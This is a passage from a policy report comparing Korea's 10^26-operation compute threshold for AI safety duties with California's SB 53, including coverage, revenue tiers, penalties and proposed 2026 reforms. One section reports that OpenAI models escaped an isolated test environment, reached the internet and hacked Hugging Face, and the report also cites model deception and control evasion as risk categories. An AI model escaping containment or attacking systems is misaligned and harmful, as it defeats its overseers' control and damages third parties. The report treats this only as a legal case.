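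At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, a training run at 10^26 operations costs about $139 million, so the cost test would have made no difference. At $1 per chip-hour, the same run would cost about $69 million and fall outside the bill. A run would then need about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to reach $100 million. A cost test thus raises the effective compute threshold as chips become cheaper, without any amendment. It doesn't help cover efficient models that become dangerous with less training, because those also cost less to train.

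Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected, among other things, that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when small, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He then convened a working group to draft a policy framework, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). A year after the veto, he signed Wiener's second bill, which kept the compute figure. The legislature accepted in the bill's findings that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and that California might then need another law.

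SB 53 is much less strict than its predecessor. The law firm ZwillGen lists the provisions it left out: safety procedures before training, yearly outside audits, incident reports within 72 hours, the ability to shut a model down completely, and penalties calculated as a percentage of computing costs. The change in penalties matters most for a large developer. One per cent of the cost of a $139 million training run would exceed SB 53's maximum penalty for a violation.

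### Which models and developers SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many different tasks. The definition excludes the large weather model from the earlier example without anyone having to assess its risks. It would also exclude most models trained only on DNA, and SB 53 has no separate threshold for biological models.

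California's total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Unlike Korea's draft notice, California's law has no clause that lets developers leave out computation that did not substantially improve the model. Suppose a developer logs 1.04 × 10^26 operations, 5 per cent of them on work lost in breakdowns. In Korea it could subtract the lost work, which would bring the total down to 9.9 × 10^25, but in California it would probably have to count everything, because the lost work was part of the training run. A developer close to 10^26 may therefore need a separate calculation for each jurisdiction.

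SB 53 is harder to apply when two companies have trained the same model. In the earlier example, company A used 9 × 10^25 operations and company B added 1.2 × 10^25. The total exceeds 10^26, so the modified model is a frontier model. But a "frontier developer" is a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold, and neither company has done so alone. On this reading nobody has duties, whereas Korea's draft notice could give B all of them. California could argue that A's training counts toward B's total, since the definition of a developer refers back to the definition of a model. But the words "the person has used" better fit the reading that counts only each company's own training.

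### Duties above and below $500 million

SB 53 defines a "large frontier developer" as a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that this definition directs the law's requirements towards the largest AI companies.

| Subject | Revenue of $500 million or less | Revenue above $500 million |
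|---|---|---|
| Report published with each new frontier model | Intended uses, restrictions, languages and similar facts | The same, plus summaries of risk assessments and their results |
| Published safety framework | Not required | Required, with a review at least once a year |
| Risks from the developer's own internal use | No regular summaries | Summaries to the state, normally every three months |
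| Critical safety incidents | Report to the state within 15 days; to a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Same |
| False or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Prohibited | Prohibited, as are false statements about following the framework |
| Staff who report dangers | Protected from retaliation | Same, plus an anonymous internal channel |
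| Civil penalty under SB 53's own penalty section | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The framework describes how the developer identifies and tests for dangerous capabilities, protects its unreleased models from theft and decides whether to release a model. The developer largely chooses its own methods but must then follow them. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer can be penalized for breaking its own framework. A company might respond by promising little, though the framework is public and customers can compare it with competitors' frameworks.

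The framework deals with "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control. Korea's concept of risk is much wider, so the earlier chatbot that exposes its users' private conversations could concern the Korean ministry without posing a catastrophic risk in California.

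### The same number with different outcomes

In Korea, the risk condition helps determine whether a developer has any duties. In California, the duties apply without a prior finding of risk, and large developers must assess the risk as part of them. By Epoch AI's estimates, Grok 3 and Grok 4 were therefore frontier models under SB 53 in January 2026, when the Korean ministry announced that no model in the world met its criteria.

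A start-up that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations could face heavier duties in Korea than in California. Suppose the model is the best in the world at breaking into computer networks, and the company had $200 million in revenue the year before. In Korea the model meets all three conditions, so the company needs a full risk management programme and must send its documents to the ministry within three months. In California the company publishes a short description of the model and reports any critical incidents, but it needs no safety framework and faces no penalty under SB 53.

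Two years later, the company's annual revenue has grown to $2 billion, and it still offers the old model although competitors have released much better ones. It is now a large frontier developer in California, with the full set of duties. In Korea, its duties for the old model may have ended, if officials judge the technology condition continuously.

The revenue test is a poor measure of danger. A training run of 2 × 10^26 operations would cost this start-up about $278 million, which it could raise from investors long before it had much revenue. But revenue is easy to establish from a company's accounts, while nobody has defined "most advanced" in Korea. California's test works reasonably well for deciding how much paperwork a company can afford, but it is harder to justify using it to exempt the start-up from a risk assessment when its model is the most dangerous one available.

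The two laws also differ in who sees the safety work. Californian developers publish their frameworks and summaries of their assessments, so outside researchers can look for gaps. However, developers may redact trade secrets and security details, and some may write mainly for public relations. The known Korean rules require developers to submit their results to the ministry, but not to publish them. Developers can be franker in confidential documents, but the public then depends on officials to read them critically. California also keeps incident reports and the summaries on internal use confidential, but its Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised incident information every year from 2027.

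California's maximum penalty for one violation is about 49 times the Korean fine, and the state's attorney general can sue without first issuing an order. Even so, if compliance costs 1 billion won (about $680,000) a year, as assumed earlier, a company that cared only about money would comply only if its chance of paying the maximum penalty for one violation exceeded about 68 per cent. Several violations in the same year would strengthen the deterrent.

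### OpenAI and the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. Bonta claims the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

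Bonta's claims, as both outlets describe them, rest on public nuisance and unfair competition law, and neither report mentions SB 53. The attack does not clearly meet SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. Three of the four categories require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth, deceiving the developer to escape its controls, counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI could dispute several of these points. It had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen the law after the attack, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

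The break-in would more easily count as an incident under the broader definition in Korea's draft notice. But the duty to report would arise only if the Act applied, which is doubtful for one of the two models because OpenAI had not released it. SB 53 closes this gap for large developers by requiring them to manage risks from internal use.

Bonta's office also complained that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions about other incidents, even though the office had served the company with an investigative subpoena in September. The Korean ministry would have even less leverage because its fines are small.

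### Federal and state law in late 2026

The United States has no federal compute threshold for AI safety duties in force. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported on 2 December that states were legislating in the absence of a comprehensive federal law. Export controls are separate because they restrict what companies may send abroad.

The number has nevertheless kept appearing in new American bills. The FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the original text would have barred states from imposing new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November one of the bill's sponsors, Lori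 Trahan, outlined a revision that would let stricter state laws stand. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the present Congress ends in early January 2027. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for rules on frontier models, but warns that divided government makes the timing uncertain.

SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to Ziosi's Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (2026). A Utah bill combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with the same $500 million revenue level. It died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

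California may be the first to reconsider the 10^26 threshold. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of frontier models and their developers. It has to consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can check the answer. Companies can estimate training compute well in advance, but outsiders cannot easily check it. The legislature would have to enact any new definition. The Korean government has no known timetable for reviewing its own threshold.

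## Proposals in 2026 to change the Korean test

South Korea has set no date for reviewing the 10^26 threshold. In March 2026, however, the Ministry of Science and ICT opened a wider review of the Act that could replace the compute condition. In August, an opposition legislator proposed letting the state designate dangerous models itself. As of mid-November, neither was known to have changed the test.

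### The ministry's study group

While drafting the decree, the ministry received comments it could not act on because the interested parties disagreed or the comments called for changes to the law. It set up a study group on 25 March to work through them during the grace period, ZDNet Korea reported. Academic societies, industry associations, civic groups and the National AI Strategy Committee nominated more than 40 experts, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun. They work in three subgroups, for academic and legal questions, industry, and civil society, and a plenary meeting merges the results. Agreement may be hard to reach, because critics had complained both that the Act was too vague for companies to apply and that it did too little for safety and human rights.

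At the first meeting the ministry listed five changes that would need an amendment of the Act:

- adding a definition of "deployer";
- limiting the deepfake rules to depictions of people;
- basing the safety test on actual risk instead of cumulative compute;
- narrowing high-impact AI and registering it in a government database;
- making public bodies publish impact assessments of their AI systems.

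ZDNet Korea, which learned of the list from the industry, says the items are examples taken from earlier comments, not a settled agenda. But companies expected the discussion to stay close to them. The outlet traces the third item to the ministry's own statement that no Korean company was in practice subject to the safety duties, which had convinced many people that the test needed a redesign.

That is a weak reason by itself. The ministry had presented the absence of Korean companies as an advantage two months earlier, and a rule for the world's most powerful models can work well without covering any Korean one. The reason also leaves open whether the new test should be stricter. A test based on "actual risk" could cover smaller models that the threshold misses, or it could exempt large ones that seem harmless. One anonymous industry source welcomed the clarification of unclear provisions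 but worried that the review would lead to more regulation.

The subgroups were to meet two or three times a month, draft their proposals in June and merge them in the third quarter. The ministry would take a plan to the National AI Strategy Committee in the fourth quarter. There are no known interim or final conclusions. *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026) reports that the committee met on 6 November and approved three items: principles for AI legislation, seven task forces and a scheme for sharing government data. The study group's plan was not among them, though it could still reach the committee before the end of the year.

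The principles suggest how the committee would receive it. Under them, ministries should amend the AI Basic Act or other existing laws before writing new ones, and clarify companies' existing duties rather than add more. They should legislate quickly if misuse of AI becomes a real danger to life, bodily safety or fundamental rights and existing law can't deal with it. Moving from compute to risk would follow the first principle but could easily conflict with the second. Compute is the only one of the three present conditions that a developer can calculate, so a test without it would be less predictable unless the government defined risk much more precisely.

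Choi Kyung-jin of the Korean association for AI law made a similar point about high-impact AI before the Act took effect, saying in Financial News' *Ten Days Before the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that unclear regulation is worse than strict regulation. His association had already sent the National Assembly proposals for amending the Act.

### Models, systems and the companies responsible

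BSA (2026), which takes part in the study group, expects the group to examine whether cumulative compute is still the right criterion, whether the duties attach to models or systems, and which companies should bear them. BSA favours attaching the duties to models. It is not known to have proposed a measure to replace compute.

The proposed definition of a deployer is relevant to the third question. European law uses this category for those that put a model to use. ZDNet Korea reports that some Koreans fear copying it would extend the law to ordinary business customers of AI services. But a deployer category could help with Article 32, because a company that connects someone else's model to a power grid could be required to report incidents to the model's developer without having to assess the whole model.

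The Federation of Korean Industries, an association of large companies, also wants responsibilities divided by role. It sent the ministry 19 requests in October, according to Busan Ilbo's *사내용 AI까지 규제?…한경협, AI기본법 19건 손질 건의* (2026). It argues that a company that turns another company's general-purpose AI into a high-impact service should manage the risks. It also wants to replace public disclosure of safety measures for high-impact AI with a duty on developers to give that information to the companies that use their AI. The same duty under Article 32 would help a company that modifies a large model and can't find out how much compute went into it.

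None of the reported requests concerns the 10^26 figure, but the federation's first one could affect Article 32 by accident. The federation asks the government to treat AI that a company uses only for its own work differently from commercial services, unless the AI is high-impact. It has office tools in mind, but if the Assembly exempted all in-house AI, developers would have no safety duties for powerful models that only their own engineers use, and it is already doubtful whether the present Act covers those models. An exemption for office tools should therefore exclude both high-impact and high-performance AI.

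### The July decree left the threshold alone

The government did amend the decree in 2026, for a different purpose. The Assembly had passed an amendment of the Act on 30 December 2025, and the parts that needed detailed rules were to take effect on 21 July 2026. In a note on the draft decree that the ministry published in May, Shin & Kim describe five subjects:

- which groups count as having difficulty using AI;
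- which AI products public bodies should consider first when they buy;
- who can receive help with the cost of AI services;
- how ministries can use a state venture fund for AI start-ups;
- how universities and companies can set up AI research institutes.

None of these concerns Article 32. Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) likewise describes the amendment that took effect on 21 July as a matter of procurement and support. BSA still gave the threshold as "currently" 10^26 in its letter of 24 August. The government could have added a new figure between May and July, but BSA is unlikely to have missed it in a letter about Article 32.

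A second amendment to the Act also does not concern the threshold. It requires state-funded projects to share their AI training data through a public platform, with exceptions for trade secrets, personal data and national security. The cabinet approved it on 13 October, and it takes effect in April 2027, according to Newspim's *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화* (2026).

### Kim Sung-won's bill

On 3 August, Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party and nine other legislators introduced a bill that would give the state a legal basis to designate and manage high-risk AI models, meaning those that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. According to 안, the sponsors argue that powerful new models have made such threats real, but that the present Act has only general provisions on high-impact AI and no adequate system for dangerous models or the cyber threats they create.

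As reported, that argument leaves out Article 32. The sponsors would have a better case if they argued that the article's safety duties apply to too few models, since the ministry said in January that they applied to none.

The bill's trigger is the danger a model could pose, and no compute figure is reported. This trigger only partly overlaps with Article 32's risk condition. A model that helps intruders break into military networks clearly threatens national security, even if its effect on individuals' rights is hard to show. The chatbot described earlier, which exposes private conversations, might meet the risk condition, but the state could hardly designate it on national security grounds.

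It is unclear which authority would designate models, what evidence it would need and what a developer would then have to do. "Manage" could mean anything from filing a risk assessment to asking permission before release. If designation only brought a model under Article 32, the maximum fine would still be 30 million won.

The bill was one of nine proposals to amend the Act that legislators introduced between 22 June and 3 August. On 7 August, seven of these were before the Assembly's science and technology committee and two were open for public comment. There is no known vote on Kim's bill since then. The committee's November principles could count for or against it. They call for quick legislation against proven dangers, but they also prioritise separate laws for defence and national security, which the Act excludes. However, the exclusion concerns AI used for national security, not commercial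 models that threaten it, so the bill could sensibly remain an amendment to the Act.

Two of the other bills deal with security but not with the compute threshold. A bill from Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party and eleven colleagues would have companies set in advance what an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) may do, and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. Such a rule could cover an agent that has access to customers' bank accounts but is built on a model too small for Article 32 to apply. Chae Hyun-il's bill would require public bodies to review security before using AI and to control what it can access. The remaining bills concern labelling, training data, workers and children.

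No other bill is known to change Article 32 or the compute threshold. One could have been missed, since legislators introduced 477 bills mentioning AI between the opening of the current Assembly and 19 October. The strategy committee classed only 15 of them as safety and trust measures and 102 as measures against misuse, according to OhmyNews' *쏟아지는 AI 입법에... 정부, 일관된 '입법 틀' 마련* (2026).

Kim Hyun's remarks suggest that stricter rules for frontier developers are not a priority for her. She told OhmyNews in September that the debate about slowing AI down was for companies already at the frontier, while Korea was still building its own models. She thought companies should solve the problem of AI escaping control, but she wanted standards for openly disclosing hacking incidents.

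### What each alternative would catch

The alternatives differ in how they would treat a model that was trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, is among the most advanced of its day, and can break into hospital networks.

| Option | Legal change needed | Known support | Would it cover the hospital-hacking model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 10^26 | None | Vice Minister Ryu defended the present test in January | No |
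| Lower the number to 10^25 | A new decree | None known | Yes |
| Base the test on actual risk | An amendment of the Act | On the ministry's list of examples in March | Yes |
| Use capability tests | An amendment, if tests replace compute | CCIA, in its 2025 comments | Yes, if the tests reveal the ability |
| Let the state designate models | An amendment of the Act | Kim Sung-won and nine co-sponsors | Yes, if the authorities learn of it and act |

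Lowering the threshold is the easiest change, but public estimates suggest that a modest reduction would add little. At 10^26, the compute condition covers Grok 3 and Grok 4. At 10^25, it would also cover Llama 3.1 405B, but still no Korean model with a complete estimate. Including DeepSeek-V3, CCIA's example, would require a threshold of about 3 × 10^24. At 10^24, the condition would cover four of the five Korean models and narrowly miss Motif 3, despite its strong performance. All these models would still have to meet the technology and risk conditions, and few of the older or smaller ones would. A lower threshold would be more useful for future models that need less training to become dangerous.

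A test of actual risk could take several forms. The Assembly might simply delete the compute condition:

safety duties apply = state-of-the-art technology **and** risk of widespread, significant harm

This would cover the hospital-hacking model, but it might not cover the security model that the government plans to build from a sovereign model, because the security model may not count as state-of-the-art. If the Assembly deleted the technology condition too, each of the roughly 1,800 companies under the Act might have to consider whether its product was dangerous enough for the duties to apply. If each spent 10 million won on this, the total would be 18 billion won, nearly all of it spent on harmless products. A low compute floor would avoid most of this expense. The floor could be 10^23 floating-point operations, the European Commission's figure for general-purpose models, with a separate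 rule for biological models.

Capability tests would give "actual risk" a definite meaning, but their results depend partly on chance. Mythos, for example, completed the British institute's simulated network attack in three of ten attempts. Suppose Korean law covered any model that succeeds at least once in ten attempts. For a model that succeeds 10 per cent of the time on average, the probability of being covered is:

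1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

With ten attempts, the same model would fall outside the duties about one time in three. With 30 attempts, it would do so only 4 per cent of the time, but a much weaker model with a 2 per cent success rate would be covered 45 per cent of the time, up from 18 per cent with ten attempts. A rule based on the measured success rate over many attempts would be fairer than one based on a single success. Tests also work better alongside a compute figure, so that developers can tell before training that the duties may apply.

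The government could use tests without waiting for the Assembly by writing them into the decree as a definition of the risk condition. The tests would then apply only to models above the compute threshold, but developers of those models would know what "grave" means.

Designation is the most flexible option, and the European Commission already has a similar power. The ministry could designate Mythos or GPT-6 Astra without knowing how much compute their developers used. But it would need evidence of what a model can do, and it can currently investigate only if a violation is reported or suspected. A developer not covered by Article 32 cannot violate it. Unless Kim's bill adds a power to demand test results, officials would have to rely on public access and foreign institutes, as the science minister did when he discussed Mythos in April. Published criteria and a right to ask for reconsideration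 would also matter, because the ministry finances Korean models and would be choosing which of their foreign competitors to designate.

### When a new test could apply

Even a quick decision would leave the current test in place for most of 2027. The last amendment took almost seven months from the Assembly's vote until its detailed rules came into effect. If the Assembly voted to replace the compute test at the end of March 2027 and the government took as long again, the new test would begin in October, nine months after the grace period could end.

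BSA wants the ministry to postpone the notice on the safety duties until the review is over. The Federation of Korean Industries wants it soon, because companies can't tell what to prepare. The ministry published the draft for comment in July but hadn't issued the final notice when the federation made its request at the end of October.
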